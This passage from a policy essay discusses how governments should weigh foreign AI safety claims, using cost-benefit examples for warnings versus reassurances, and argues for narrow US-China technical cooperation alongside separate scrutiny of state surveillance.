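A foreign government can go wrong by accepting a safety claim that leaves out the worst news, or by dismissing sound work because of where it came from. Outsiders made both mistakes with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The IAEA's safety advisers accepted the incomplete Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident. The Reagan administration doubted Soviet compliance with the limit on the size of underground nuclear tests because it relied on a formula for estimating explosive yield that did not fit the rock at the Soviet test site.

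It can be worse to wrongly dismiss a safety claim or to wrongly believe it, depending on whether the claim is a warning or a reassurance. Suppose rerunning the test behind a warning costs $50,000, and acting on the warning, if it is true, would prevent $10 million of damage. The rerun is worth the money if the warning has more than a 1 in 200 chance of being right. A government that ignores Chinese warnings on principle gives up protection that costs little compared with the damage it could prevent.

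Reassurances need much stronger evidence. If using a model would save a ministry $1 million, but a dangerous model would cost it $50 million, the ministry should use it only if the chance of danger is below 2%. Even the honest clean report in the earlier worked example would not be enough, because it left a 9% chance of danger.

Rerunning published tests helps keep readers from dismissing sound results, but it does little to stop them from trusting too much, because nobody can rerun a test they have never heard of. To guard against misplaced trust, a government has to compare what a country publishes with what others publish about similar models, and ask directly about the gaps. Dismissing all of a country's research makes this harder. Chinese researchers who publish bad news about Chinese models take a risk at home, and they have less reason to take it if foreigners ignore their work.

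### Should cooperation stay technical?

Many successes so far have come from keeping the subject narrow. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate, despite their mistrust, on cybersecurity and crisis communication, where both are vulnerable. If American negotiators had insisted on discussing Xinjiang, or Chinese negotiators on discussing chips, there would probably be no agreement on an incident channel. An early warning about a dangerous model could save lives in both countries, including people their governments mistreat.

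The objection is that if every forum makes the same choice, none will deal with misuse by the state. The joint exercises tested for fraud, leaks and hacking. The Paris Call concentrates on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves human rights and privacy largely to other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has not yet shown how it secures its independence. Dissidents could reasonably conclude that governments have defined AI safety to exclude protection from governments themselves.

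Narrow cooperation can also make this problem worse. If a country's name appears on a joint safety report, its officials can cite the report when someone asks about police surveillance, even though the testers never examined the surveillance.

On balance, governments should still accept the narrow agreements, because refusing to exchange warnings about biological weapons would not free any dissidents. They should separately fund people who do not depend on the talks to investigate state misuse of AI, including misuse by their own police. Joint reports should state plainly that the testers did not examine government surveillance. If one participant vetoes that sentence, the others can publish it themselves.
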